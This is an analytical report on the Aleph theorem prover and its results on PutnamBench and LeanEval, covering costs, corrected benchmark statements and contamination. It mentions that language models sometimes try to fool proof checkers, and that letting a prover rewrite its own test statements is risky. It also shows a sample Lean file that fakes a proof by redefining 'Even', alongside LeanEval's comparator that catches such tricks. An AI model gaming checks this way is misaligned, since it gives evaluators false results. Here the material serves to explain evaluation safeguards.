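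The gap is large, but Kona had learned sudoku, while the language models had no special training for it. Logical Intelligence argued that the comparison was fair because Kona learned the rules without seeing solved puzzles, and because training language models on sudoku would only test their memory. It also reported an experiment in which a model trained on half-hidden solutions still learned to produce complete ones. Even so, a model that has learned the rules of one puzzle has an advantage over general models given the puzzle in a prompt. The $4 also excludes the cost of training Kona.

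The company also turned off code execution for the language models. It explained that they would otherwise write a short program that tries digits and backtracks when they conflict, which would test their coding instead of their reasoning. That restriction is sensible for a study of unaided reasoning, but it makes the result a poor guide to Aleph, whose language models constantly get help from Lean and its tactics.

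The company concluded from these results that more computation could not solve the problem, because the limit lies in the structure of language models. A test that ended some attempts after 90 seconds can't establish that. The results support only the smaller claim that a specialized energy-based model can solve sudoku much faster and more cheaply than the general language models of early 2026 could without tools. Whittington's much simpler model, trained in a fraction of a second, suggests that this result is weak evidence about harder problems. His percentage and Kona's come from different sets of puzzles, so they don't show which model is better.

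No outside researchers seem to have published a test of Kona. Anyone could watch the sudoku demonstration, but Logical Intelligence chose the task, set the conditions and reported the totals. The papers by Chen and colleagues and by Whittington support energy-based reasoning as an approach, using models the researchers built themselves.

#### Release status and a second model

Logical Intelligence has described Kona's status inconsistently. In January, the company planned to start pilots by the end of March and to add demonstrations of chess and Go. In February, it called Kona the first commercial energy-based reasoning model, but the May release was an alpha, which normally means an early version for testing.

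By September, the company was presenting Kona as a tool that learns from a customer's data. In TWiT's summary, a customer supplies a dataset of stable and unstable molecules, and Kona learns which properties the stable ones share, then searches for new candidates. This is narrower than the general-purpose model with machine-verifiable reasoning that Logical Intelligence had promised in December 2025 to deliver in 2026.

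Since May, a second model, Gesha, has appeared on Logical Intelligence's website. One version of the homepage labels Kona "spatial" and Gesha "textual". Another labels Kona "for EBMs" and Gesha "for LLMs", and links to a post about "turbocharged inference". These pages are weak evidence because they look unfinished, and one still has "0X" in place of an efficiency figure. But Lean proofs are text, so if the labels reflect a real division of work, the company may now expect Gesha to help with proofs more than Kona.

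#### LeCun's role

LeCun has made a general case for energy-based models, and in the January press release about his appointment he also called Logical Intelligence the first company to move energy-based reasoning "from a research concept to products". He shared the 2018 Turing Award, so his support is a good reason to take the approach seriously. But he has a formal position at the company, and he was speaking about energy-based reasoning, not Aleph's scores.

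LeCun's main company is Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which he left Meta to start, according to Business Today's *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board* (2026). AMI Labs builds world models, AI systems that learn how a physical environment behaves and use this to predict and plan. LeCun was still arguing for that work in July, when Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reported on a talk in which he explained why he considers large language models a dead end. Aleph's PutnamBench result fits poorly with that view.

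### Which models Aleph calls

The best evidence is Logical Intelligence's January 2026 post about its own PutnamBench run, in which the company named GPT-5.2 and described Aleph's reasoning models as "currently standard LLMs". It discussed combining Aleph with Kona only under the heading "What's next".

A post from 21 January is harder to interpret. Logical Intelligence described Aleph in the present tense as a layer that "coordinates calls to Kona, LLMs, and other tools", and a few lines later cited Aleph's near-perfect PutnamBench score. A reader of this post alone could reasonably conclude that Kona helped to get the score. The more specific post contradicts that, so the quoted phrase probably describes what the company designed Aleph to do. Alternatively, the company may have started to connect Kona for other work.

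In its December 2025 press release, Logical Intelligence acknowledged that Aleph ran on an LLM but called its score "a strong signal" that energy-based architectures offer a path to trustworthy AI. That doesn't follow, because the score of a prover that runs on a language model is evidence about language models, the orchestration and Lean. Bodnia argued more modestly in the same release that the company had built Aleph to test the mathematical environment it was preparing for its core model. The score does support this, since it shows that the company could build a strong prover around whatever model it had available, which would make Kona easier to try out later.

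Logical Intelligence mentions fine-tuning and uses models like ChatGPT for training tasks, but neither is evidence that Aleph is an energy-based model. Developers routinely fine-tune language models, often using a stronger model's output. The company already mentioned the fine-tuning in November 2025, shortly before it described Aleph as built on an LLM.

The company has not named the model or models Aleph used for the other three benchmarks in the May announcement (VeriSoftBench, LeanEval and Verina), or for the August run in which Aleph solved the last PutnamBench problems. In each case, Aleph may have used GPT-5.2, a newer language model, or several models together.

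Kona probably did not contribute to the May scores. In its 14 May post, Logical Intelligence wrote that energy-based models "will finally allow" verified code generation to scale, which puts their contribution in the future. The company also had a strong commercial reason to mention Kona if it had helped, since four first places would have been Kona's best advertisement so far. Two weeks later, the company explained that people and software had checked Aleph's long geometry proof because LLMs tend to make things up and sometimes try to fool checkers, which suggests that Aleph still relied on LLMs.

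It is unknown whether Logical Intelligence has since connected Kona to Aleph. The unnamed "reasoning architectures" on its current product page could include Kona, but the wording would fit equally well if the company only planned to add it.

### The case for energy-based models, and the doubts

Logical Intelligence's argument is mainly about efficiency. In its January post on energy-based reasoning, the company made three complaints about language models. They write in order, so changing an early step usually means regenerating everything after it. Their basic training rewards predicting the next token instead of getting a long argument right. And their reasoning consists of separate tokens, which a gradient can't adjust a little at a time. According to the company's 14 May post, developers usually respond by generating more outputs, then adding a second model to criticize the first, and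 then a verifier. The company called this approach brute force. It conceded that the approach can work in narrow areas but argued that it won't scale efficiently forever.

The case for an energy-based model is stronger when a program comes with a proof. Logical Intelligence points out that the specification, the code and the proof have to agree, so a change to one can break the others. An energy function could score all three together and show where they conflict. The company would keep language models to translate between people and software, and use energy-based models for the search in between.

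This might also help a prover with false lemmas such as `step2` in the earlier worked example. A good energy function would assign a high energy to the plan containing that lemma before the prover started work on the plan. Learning such a function is difficult. Counting repeated digits in a grid is easy, but judging whether an unfamiliar inequality is true can be as hard as proving or disproving it.

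Models that are not energy-based can also score unfinished work. Aristotle and Hilbert already use such models to judge unfinished proofs, and Lean's error messages show where a proof fails. The company's complaint that a failed plan gives no information about what went wrong therefore applies much less to a prover like Aleph than to a language model that answers in a single attempt.

Kona could also have trouble with Lean code because the code is discrete. A small move in latent space may improve a sudoku grid gradually, but Lean accepts or rejects exact text, and one wrong theorem name makes a proof fail. Kona's decoder would have to turn every promising point in latent space into valid code, and the company has not published an example of this.

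Users of the Lean community's Zulip chat raised some of these questions in December 2025, before the company had named GPT-5.2. Jiang, who started the discussion, wondered why a completely new architecture wasn't much bigger news. Gerben Koopman found the claim of a non-autoregressive model strange, because language comes in sequence. Nikolas Kuhn thought the idea made intuitive sense for proofs, which have a fixed beginning and end and a middle to fill in. Kelly Davis replied that a language model with a long context can do much the same thing by looking back at its own earlier text, and that it wasn't clear which approach was better.

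Eric Wieser supported the guess about diffusion by citing a LinkedIn description of LI-1.0, in which all the pieces of a puzzle move together "like magnets". LI-1.0 is the energy-based model, but the thread was about Aleph.

The sharpest critic, whose account no longer exists, saw "red flags" in the lack of published research and guessed that the company had come to theorem proving from cryptocurrency. This user became more positive after reading that Aleph ran on an LLM, and judged that the company was probably doing solid work. But in the same message, the user described the company as confident that its energy-based model was "doing the heavy lifting", so the press release had still left the wrong impression. The user also complained that the release didn't credit Lean, which was very likely the source of all the certainty the company advertised. This is the strongest criticism, because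 a better model can find more proofs, or find them more cheaply, but can't make an accepted proof any more certain.

### How to test the claim

The company could test its claim by running the same version of Aleph twice, once with a language model and once with Kona doing part of the work. Both runs would use the same problems, the same access to Mathlib and other libraries, and the same limits on time and money. The company would then compare the number of proofs that Lean accepts and the cost of each. Kona would pass if its run produced more accepted proofs for the same money, or as many for less.

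The first test would probably have to give Kona a limited job, since the company has not shown that Kona can write Lean. A language model could propose ten plans for a theorem, and Kona could choose which to try first. A third run should have a second language model rank the plans at the same cost as Kona. Without that run, an improvement might only show that ranking plans helps, whichever model does it. The report should also give the cost of training Kona, which a low price per problem would not reflect.

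PutnamBench would be a poor choice of problems because provers that use language models already solve nearly all of it, so Kona could lower the cost but hardly raise the score. New problems about software would be better because the models could not have seen the solutions in training, and because the company's argument is about keeping specifications, code and proofs consistent.

Logical Intelligence is well placed to run such a test because it designed Aleph to work with different reasoning models. A participant in Jiang's thread quoted a message on X in which Bodnia wrote that Aleph began as an internal tool "to compare our model with other models". The company has not published results from such a comparison on Lean proofs.

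## PutnamBench: competition mathematics

PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, each with a formal statement in Lean. The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Contestants get 12 problems in two three-hour sessions and can score up to 120 points, but the median score is typically zero. A team at the University of Texas at Austin released the benchmark in July 2024, when the AI systems the team tested could solve only one of the Lean problems. Aleph finished the whole set in August 2026.

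### The problems and their Lean statements

*PUTNAMBENCH* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how two doctoral students and five undergraduates translated the first 640 problems by hand over several months. Each translation took about 25 minutes on average, and a second person then spent about ten minutes checking it. The students also wrote versions for Isabelle and Coq, two other proof assistants, but Aleph's scores are for Lean. Most of the problems involve algebra or analysis. Few involve geometry or probability, because the existing libraries of formal mathematics had too little material on those subjects.

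One of the easiest problems, B1 from 1988, is about products of two whole numbers a and b that are both at least 2. Contestants have to show that every such product equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. The Lean statement on University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench*, the benchmark's official site, is equivalent to this one, which has `sorry` in place of the proof:

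```lean
theorem putnam_1988_b1 (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      a * b = 1 + x * y + x * z + y * z := by
  sorry
```

The symbols ∃ and ∧ mean "there exist" and "and". The one idea the proof needs is to choose x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. The right side is then (a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1, which multiplies out to ab. For example, a = 3 and b = 5 give 8 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 15. Once a prover has made that choice, Lean's tactics for routine algebra can finish the proof.

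About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. Problem B5 from 2008, for example, is to find all continuously differentiable functions that turn every rational number into a rational number with the same denominator. The answer is x + n and −x + n, for every integer n. PutnamBench keeps such answers separate from the theorems, so a prover can either be given the correct answer and only have to prove it, or attempt the harder task of finding the answer too.

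The harder task is also harder to grade. In *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, 2024), the thread that announced the benchmark on the Lean community's chat server, Adam Topaz pointed out that a prover could answer a question by repeating it. Asked for all functions with some property, it could reply "the set of all functions with that property", and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a proper answer. Aleph's score avoids this problem because it is for the easier task. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao et al., 2026) lists it among the leaderboard's results "with answers".

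### Scores before Aleph

Tsoukalas and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten attempts at each of the 640 Lean problems, and it proved only problem B1 from 1988. COPRA, an agent that lets the same model try again after seeing Lean's error messages, also proved only that problem. ReProver, a smaller model trained for Lean, proved none. GPT-4o often wrote code for Lean 3, the previous version of the language, even when prompted to use Lean 4.

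Newer models did no better at first. In March 2025, Tsoukalas reported that o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1 had each attempted all 657 problems then in the benchmark once and solved none. Many of the proofs looked right but failed on syntax. Tsoukalas expected that an agent using one of these models could take first place if it revised its proofs repeatedly. Six months later, Hilbert took first place with a similar approach and a newer model.

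The best provers passed 2% on PutnamBench in the spring of 2025, although one account of Aleph's rise puts them below that "last summer", meaning the summer of 2025. In February, *Goedel-Prover* (2025) reported first place on the leaderboard with 7 of 644 problems, and in March the best entry had 8 of 657. In April, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported 49 of 658, or 7.4%, and a smaller version of the same model solved 13 others, bringing the total to 62. By July, *Seed-Prover* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, had reported 201 of 657 for the prover's light setting and 331, or 50.4%, for its medium setting, which uses more computation.

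The table compares the scores that each prover's makers reported with those on the January 2026 leaderboard, as reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

| Prover | Date | Makers' score | Share | January 2026 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 49 of 658 | 7.4% | 47 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 331 of 657 | 50.4% | 329 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 86 of 644 | 13.4% | 86 |
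| Hilbert | September 2025 | 462 of 660 | 70.0% | 462 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 580 of 660 | 87.9% | 581 |

Some of the counts differ by one or two, possibly because the team had corrected a few statements. The totals differ because the benchmark kept growing and some researchers used old versions. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) still counts 644 problems, several months after other papers had moved to 657 or 658. The benchmark had 660 problems by November 2025 and 672 in December, when the team added the problems from that month's competition.

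Seed-Prover 1.5's 580 solved problems are 88% of 660, but 86% of 672 with the 12 newest problems included. The lower figure is a little unfair because it counts all 12 as failures, although ByteDance tested the prover on them separately and it solved some. The number of solved problems is safer to compare, as long as the reader knows which problems the prover attempted.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* claims a significant advantage over Aleph. The claim was correct against Aleph's November score of 500, but it was out of date by 22 December, when Aleph's leaderboard score was 637.

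### Aleph's four runs

Aleph solved 672 problems over four runs. After each of the first three, Logical Intelligence raised the budget per problem and reran Aleph on the unsolved problems. Each average in the lower half of the table covers only the problems Aleph first solved in that run.

| | November 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved so far | 500 of 660 | 637 of 672 | 668 of 672 | 672 of 672 |
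| Newly solved | 500 | 137 | 31 | 4 |
| Cost limit per problem | $100 | $300 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Average time | 2 h 48 min | 13 h 34 min | 25 h 56 min | Not published |
| Average lines of Lean | 730 | 1,285 | 1,887 | Not published |
| Average Lean checks | 1,841 | 4,241 | 6,569 | Not published |

The 668 in the May announcement was therefore the four-month-old January score, and the final four problems came three months after the announcement.

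The problems vary widely in difficulty. According to Logical Intelligence's August report, the easiest took Aleph two and a half minutes and cost nine cents, while the slowest took 69 hours. The proofs range from seven to 7,598 lines. Comparing the August report's averages for all 672 problems with the earlier figures shows that the last four proofs average more than 5,000 lines. Lean checks seem to cost little compared with calls to language models. The problem that needed the most checks, 37,061, was among the first 500, none of which cost more than $103.

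The company wrote in its January report that Aleph solved 668 problems "on a single attempt per problem". This is misleading because, although Aleph launched each problem once within each run, most of the later successes came on a second or third launch. The August report no longer includes the phrase and describes the relaunches near the top.

Aleph's score is not comparable with a student's. Aleph spent an average of about six hours on each problem, which is the length of the entire Putnam exam. It can also use a library of existing theorems, which students can't, and it is given answers that students have to find themselves. Students do have the advantage of writing their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

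Logical Intelligence sent the PutnamBench team, which manages the leaderboard, the proofs from each of its last three runs to verify. The team published the December results after a week, the January results after two days and the August results on the same day. Such quick turnarounds are plausible because Lean can check the proofs automatically. The official site asks that each entry come with a paper describing the general method, but the team appears to have accepted the company's web pages instead for Aleph.

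### What the last problems cost

Logical Intelligence reported average costs per solved problem of about $23, $54, $68 and $73.98 after the four runs. From December on, each average covers all the problems solved up to that point, so the cheap early problems hold it down. The totals show what each new batch cost:

| Run | Total cost of all solved problems | Added cost | Problems added | Cost per added problem |
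|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $11,669.37 | $11,669.37 | 500 | $23 |
| December 2025 | $34,544.45 | $22,875.08 | 137 | $167 |
| January 2026 | $45,377.66 | $10,833.21 | 31 | $349 |
| August 2026 | $49,713.80 | $4,336.14 | 4 | $1,084 |

Multiplying the rounded averages by the number of solved problems gives nearly the same results for the last three runs, about $167, $356 and $1,073. The last four problems therefore cost more than 40 times as much each as the first 500. Costs rose in December partly because the company chose to use more expensive models, so the figures don't measure difficulty alone.

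They also don't show what the company spent in each run, because it counts the cost of a failed attempt only when Aleph later solves the problem. The November average of $23 leaves out the 160 problems that Aleph failed to solve. If it spent the full $100 on each, the failures cost $16,000, more than the successes, and the real cost per solved problem was about $55. Much of that money then appears in the December total of $22,875. Logical Intelligence's December report implies that this total includes $100 from the first run for each of about 110 of the 137 new problems, or roughly $11,000.

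The August total covers every problem, since none remained unsolved, but it omits the cost of some failed attempts. Aleph corrected the formal statements of 28 problems, and for those the company counts only the money spent after the correction. The limits on the earlier runs suggest that the missing cost could be as much as roughly $7,700, with up to $100 each for fifteen problems, $400 each for twelve and $1,400 for one. Including all of it would raise the total to about $57,400 and the average to about $85 per problem.

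A correction probably also explains why the cost increase in the August figures is lower than expected. Four problems still unsolved after three runs should have cost up to $1,400 each, or about $5,600 in total, before the final run began, but the recorded increase is only $4,336. Aleph made its 28th correction between the January and August reports, which would have reset the cost of one problem to zero. The figures fit three problems at $1,400 to $1,470 each and one at less than $100. In that case, the average of $1,084 would understate the cost of the three hardest problems.

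### The faulty statements

Readers began finding mistakes in PutnamBench 23 minutes after Tsoukalas announced it. David Renshaw noticed one in 2008 B5, the problem about denominators, which the team had used as an example in its paper. The statement gave a condition as a default value, which Lean doesn't enforce inside a theorem, so the theorem was about every possible condition instead of the intended one. Eric Wieser found a geometry problem in which every triangle had zero area, and a few statements to which Lean had automatically added meaningless variables.

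Tsoukalas acknowledged that the team had not written proofs of the theorems, so it could not be sure the statements were the most natural ones. In the same thread, Joseph Myers observed that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement until someone has formalized a solution to it. A good prover attempts to formalize a solution to every problem, so it is useful for finding mistakes in the statements.

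Aleph had the Lean statement and the original English problem, so it could compare them. When they didn't match, it proposed a correction and proved the corrected theorem. The company reported 15 corrections in December and 12 more in January. In August it reported a total of 28, about 4% of the benchmark. Its staff checked each one by hand, and the PutnamBench team accepted all of them into the official dataset.

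Logical Intelligence's January post about the 668 result mentions only 15 flawed statements, although the company's run report from the same month gives 27. The post may repeat the December figure. It describes the 15 as statements for which Aleph found counterexamples, so the other 12 may instead have been flawed without being false.

Letting a prover change its own test is risky, because a small change can make a theorem much easier to prove. The PutnamBench team's review is the main protection against this. The corrected statements are also public, so anyone can compare them with the English versions.

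Because of the corrections, Aleph's score is slightly higher than earlier provers could have reached. False statements can't be proved, so provers that attempted the original versions had fewer solvable problems. But the difference is too small to change the ranking. Without the 27 corrected problems, Aleph's January score would have been 641, compared with 581 for Seed-Prover 1.5. Even with credit for all 27, Seed-Prover 1.5 would have scored only 608. The corrections didn't affect the November comparison with Hilbert, because the company had excluded every problem whose statement Aleph had changed.

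Later provers benefited from a cleaner benchmark. Moalla and colleagues mostly tested h1 on the version of 23 July 2026. For a follow-up on the last two problems, they used the version of 26 August, the day after Aleph's perfect score appeared on the leaderboard. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives both the benchmark version and the number of problems.

### Unequal budgets

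The January leaderboard lists an average of $68 per problem for Aleph, ten days on an H20 (an Nvidia AI chip) for Seed-Prover 1.5, and "avg pass@1840" for Hilbert. These units are hard to convert into one another. If an H20 cost $1 an hour, ten days would cost $240, so Seed-Prover 1.5 may have used more computing per problem than Aleph despite its lower score. The actual cost depends on who owns the chips and how they use them.

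The term pass@n causes the most confusion. It originally meant that at least one of a model's n independent attempts succeeded. That worked when a model wrote a whole proof in one go, but an agent can call a model thousands of times within one attempt. Jason Rute explained in another thread on the Lean chat server, *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos* (Xue, 2026), that some researchers count every model call and others count only complete runs of the agent. Rute's example was Aleph and Hilbert, which use similar approaches and are both expensive but had vastly different pass@n figures on the leaderboard.

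More computation can greatly raise a prover's score without any change to its design. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 problems with 32 attempts per problem and 49 with 1,024. The first version of Seed-Prover solved 201 on its light setting and 331 on its medium setting. Chung and colleagues reported that Goedel-Architect solved 200 problems with its first plans and 508 after 16 rounds of refinement, using the same open-weight model throughout. Each doubling of the number of rounds added roughly the same number of solved problems.

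A fair comparison would run two provers at the same cost, or report a curve of problems solved against money spent. Rute asked for such curves in Tsoukalas's thread in July 2024. Logical Intelligence has published charts that relate cost to time and proof length. It also gives the score after each run, which is close to such a curve, but the settings differ between points.

An ordinary coding agent is the simplest useful baseline. In late 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* tested off-the-shelf agents on PutnamBench and checked their proofs with SafeVerify, a tool that compares each proof with the original statement. The best setup solved 213 problems, and all the setups together solved 220. Aleph had solved 637 by the end of December, though it probably had a much larger budget. With a newer model, h1 later closed almost all of this gap.

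### Had the models seen the solutions?

Putnam problems and their solutions have been in books and on websites for decades, so language models have almost certainly been trained on many of them. PutnamBench offers some protection against memorization because a model still has to write a formal proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues searched public repositories in 2024 and found no formal proofs of the problems in any of the three languages. They also kept their own proofs out of the benchmark, and the PutnamBench instructions included a request that entrants not post theirs publicly.

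This protection is weaker now than in 2024 because some later teams have published their proofs. It also doesn't cover what Tsoukalas and colleagues called indirect contamination, in which a model learns the informal solution and then only has to translate it. Aleph may therefore be remembering the main idea for an old problem instead of discovering it. A high score would still show that it can turn ideas into Lean, which is the more relevant skill for proofs about software. The models that scored zero in March 2025 had probably read many of the same solutions, so knowing them was not enough.

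The 2025 competition, held on 6 December 2025, is a better test because its problems were new. An official proctor gave the problems to AxiomProver, a system from the company Axiom, as each session began. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), AxiomProver proved eight of the 12 in Lean within the exam time and eventually proved all 12. Aleph's results on these problems are less precisely documented. The December report suggests that Aleph solved all 12 in the run submitted on 15 December, nine days after the exam. It had certainly solved at least eight by early January, because only four problems in the whole benchmark remained unsolved.

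Aleph cannot have learned those solutions in advance, but it could have looked them up if it had internet access. *Beyond the Library* (2026) turned off all internet access when testing its agent on 32 randomly chosen Putnam problems, to stop it from finding existing proofs. Logical Intelligence's run reports don't mention any such restriction, and Aleph later found and used a public Lean repository in its geometry work, so lookup is a reasonable concern. It is a less likely explanation for the eight proofs AxiomProver produced during the exam, and those proofs make it plausible that Aleph also solved the new problems without copying. Even if Aleph copied all 12, its January score would still be at least 656 without them.

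### What a full score still distinguishes

First place on PutnamBench no longer separates Aleph from its competitors. When Asher and colleagues checked the leaderboard on 30 September 2026, four systems had solved all 672 problems with the answers provided: Aleph, Humanfia, NEAR AI's prover and Forall. A fifth, Midas Prover, had solved all 672 without being given the answers, which is more impressive because it also had to find them. Asher and colleagues described competition benchmarks as saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the score to rank them.

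Systems with similar scores can still be ranked by cost. Asher and colleagues gave seven language models one attempt each at 52 lemmas from other areas of mathematics. The models solved between 45 and 52, too close to rank them reliably, but the cost per solved lemma ranged from 4 cents to 53 cents. A similar comparison on PutnamBench would need a common way of counting costs. *Eureka* (2026), a November paper that includes PutnamBench among its tests, proposes an "all-in" cost that covers every run and every helper agent up to the first accepted proof, and all runs on problems that remain unsolved. It also reports separately on the run that produced the proof. Aleph's August figures come close to the all-in standard but leave out the attempts before corrections.

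The harder problems can also still distinguish between methods. *LEVER* (2026) ranks all 672 problems by the cost of NEAR AI's cheapest successful attempt at each. Among the 50 most expensive, 20 needed more than one attempt, and one took five and a half days. The median time was an hour and a half for the next 100 and about 20 minutes for the remaining 520 or so. *LEVER* compares search methods on the middle group, because the easiest problems reveal little and the hardest are too slow to run repeatedly. A perfect score on a small fixed budget would be more informative than another perfect score without that limit.

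Myers suggested a different use in Xue's thread. Researchers could give a prover the same problem many times, without letting it learn between attempts, and study how the time, cost and method vary. Aleph's reports give one successful proof for each problem, so they don't show how often Aleph would succeed again with the same budget. That success rate could matter more to a customer who needs a proof by a deadline than whether Aleph eventually solved the last four problems.

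## LeanEval: hard theorems on an open leaderboard

LeanEval, also written lean-eval, is a collection of hard theorems for AI systems to prove in Lean, with a public leaderboard on Lean's official website. Its code repository, lean-eval's *Lean Eval* (2026), dates from 10 April 2026, and the leaderboard was recording solutions by the end of that month. Aleph's first entry was on 7 May. A week later, when the competition was still very new, Logical Intelligence announced that Aleph was in first place.

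### Who chooses the problems

Anyone can propose a problem, and the organizers review it before adding it. Mathematician and Lean developer Kim Morrison contributed many of the entries in the June catalog, lean-eval's *Problems*. The entries range from textbook facts about differential equations to Fermat's Last Theorem, and many include a sketch of a known proof.

The introduction to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* calls for problems that are hard but usually not open, preferably with a public proof in ordinary language. Stating each theorem should require no more than about a page of definitions that Mathlib lacks. If the Lean statement is correct, repeated failures on a known theorem reveal more about the provers than failures on an open conjecture, which may be false. The main task is formalization, since the prover can follow an argument that mathematicians already accept.

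The organizers also hoped that, at launch, most of the problems would be too hard for public frontier models and for simple orchestration layers built on them. Aleph is an orchestration layer, though perhaps not a simple one, and it had solved about half of the problems by mid-May.

Anyone can also submit a solution. Entrants first used a form on GitHub, but have had a dedicated server since 2 September, according to the project's current documentation, lean-eval's *Lean Eval*. They log in, name a problem and point to an exact version of their proof. The server archives the files before checking them. Accepted proofs become public after two months, unless the entrant keeps the code private.

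### One problem: the Brouwer fixed-point theorem

Imagine two identical maps. One lies flat on a table, and someone crumples the other and drops it on top, with no part sticking out over the edge. At least one point on the crumpled map is then directly above the same point on the flat one. This follows from the Brouwer fixed-point theorem, which is one of the LeanEval problems. The official statement is equivalent to this one:

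```lean
import Mathlib

theorem brouwer {n : ℕ} (K : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin n)))
    (compact : IsCompact K) (convex : Convex ℝ K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (f : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin n) → EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin n))
    (cont : ContinuousOn f K) (stays : ∀ x ∈ K, f x ∈ K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, f x = x := by
  sorry
```

`K` is a region of n-dimensional space, and `f` moves each point of `K` to some point of `K` without tearing the region. The theorem is that `f` leaves at least one point where it was. This can fail if `K` is not both convex and compact. Rotating a ring by a quarter turn moves every point, but a ring is not convex, because a straight line between two of its points can cross the hole. Shifting an infinite line by one unit also moves every point, but the line is unbounded, and a compact region here must be bounded and include its edges.

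In one dimension the proof is short. If `f` sends the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then f(x) − x is at least zero at x = 0 and at most zero at x = 1, so it equals zero somewhere in the interval. Higher dimensions need a different idea. A standard proof shows that if `f` moved every point of a solid ball, one could continuously push the whole ball onto its surface while keeping every point of the surface fixed. Proving this impossible usually takes algebraic topology, and Mathlib has little of what the proof needs.

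According to the notes on Aleph's entries in the 1 June copy of lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, its first attempt relied on a fact about higher-dimensional spheres that is itself a LeanEval problem, and Aleph couldn't prove it. The company's staff then told Aleph to follow a proof by John Milnor and avoid the relevant parts of algebraic topology, because they judged Mathlib's coverage of them too thin. The second attempt succeeded.

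### How the comparator checks a proof

A Lean file can compile without errors and still not prove the intended theorem. This one appears to prove that 7 is even:

```lean
import Mathlib

namespace Submission

def Even (_ : ℕ) : Prop := True

theorem seven_is_even : Even 7 := True.intro

end Submission
```

Lean accepts the file because it defines its own `Even`, which is true of every number. A grader who looked only at the theorem would miss the trick. A solver could also add an axiom or an extra assumption, or change the notation so that a familiar symbol means something else. Lean files can also run programs while they compile, and a solver could use one to try to record a theorem that has no valid proof.

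LeanEval uses a program called the comparator to catch these problems. It works as follows:

1. The organizers put the official statement in a file that the solver must not change, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The solver writes the proof in separate files, which can include new definitions and lemmas. A fixed linking file tells the comparator which theorem to check.
3. The comparator compiles the files in a sandbox, which limits what the solver's code can do to the rest of the computer.
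4. It compares the compiled version of the solver's theorem with the official one, including the definitions that the statement uses. The false `Even` would fail this test.
5. It finds every axiom that the proof depends on and rejects the proof if any of them is not on the permitted list.
6. It replays the finished proof through the Lean kernel and through nanoda, the independently written checker. Both have to accept it.

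The permitted axioms are normally the three that Mathlib relies on. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets Lean treat equivalent objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type. Lean also records `sorry` as an axiom, so the same test catches missing proofs.

Aleph's proof for a problem about splitting whole numbers into sums shows how the axiom rule works in practice. The proof twice used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code. This tactic requires an extra axiom, which in effect assumes that the compiler made no mistakes. Logical Intelligence's staff replaced both uses by hand with `decide`, which makes the kernel do the calculation. This was easy because the calculations were tiny, and the staff explained that rerunning Aleph in a stricter mode would only have taken longer.

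The double check in the last step can fail, as the false proof from July 2026 showed, but a faulty official statement is a more likely source of error, and the comparator can't detect one. The risk is greater when a problem requires definitions as well as proofs. One problem on a later copy of lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, from November, requires the solver to construct the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object used to study the curve. The conditions that identify the correct object all start from a point on the curve with coordinates in a given number system, and some curves have no such point. For those curves, the solver could define the Jacobian as a single point, which is usually wrong, and still satisfy every condition in the statement. Curves that have such a point would still need the real construction, so the problem remains very hard, but it is a little easier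 than its title suggests. The organizers number the revisions of each statement, so they can fix such gaps without confusing old solutions with new ones.

### The May scores

Logical Intelligence published three sets of LeanEval scores, and Aleph's score appears to drop from the first set to the last. The table also includes the leaderboard's own figures from 1 June.

| Where the scores appeared | Problems | Aleph | Seed Prover | Aristotle |
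|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company post, 14 May | 60 | 31 | Not listed | 27 |
| Company product page, undated | 60 | 32 | Not listed | 28 |
| Company post, 20 May | 55 | 27 | 26 | 24 |
| Leaderboard, 1 June | 112 | 43 | 45 | 38 |

The leaderboard's records indicate that the figures out of 60 came first. ByteDance's Seed Prover made its first submission on 20 May, so any ranking that includes it dates from then or later. The rankings out of 60 very likely predate that submission, because they omit Seed Prover. Each lists three systems, the third with 19 or 21 solved problems, and Seed Prover's 26 would have placed it higher. It could not have dropped out after being listed, because accepted solutions stay on the record permanently, according to lean-eval's leaderboard documentation.

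Solutions stay on the record, so Aleph can't have lost four or five of them either. The company probably changed what it counted. LeanEval includes a few test problems, such as proving that 2 + 2 = 4, which let entrants try out the submission system and don't count toward the official score. By 1 June there were seven, and Aleph had solved five. If the figures out of 60 included five test problems, Aleph's official scores were 26 and then 27 of 55, which matches the post of 20 May. Subtracting five from Aristotle's scores gives 22 and 23, which also fits with its 24 on 20 May.

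On this reading, Logical Intelligence's 14 May post slightly overstated Aleph's result. It implied that Aleph had solved just over half of the benchmark, but the official share was 47%. The ranking was correct, because removing the tests still leaves Aleph four problems ahead of Aristotle.

Aleph's lead was much smaller by the second announcement, when it was one problem ahead of ByteDance's Seed Prover. Seed Prover made its first submission the same day Logical Intelligence listed it with 26 solved problems, so ByteDance had apparently entered with a large batch of finished proofs.

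### How the ranking changed

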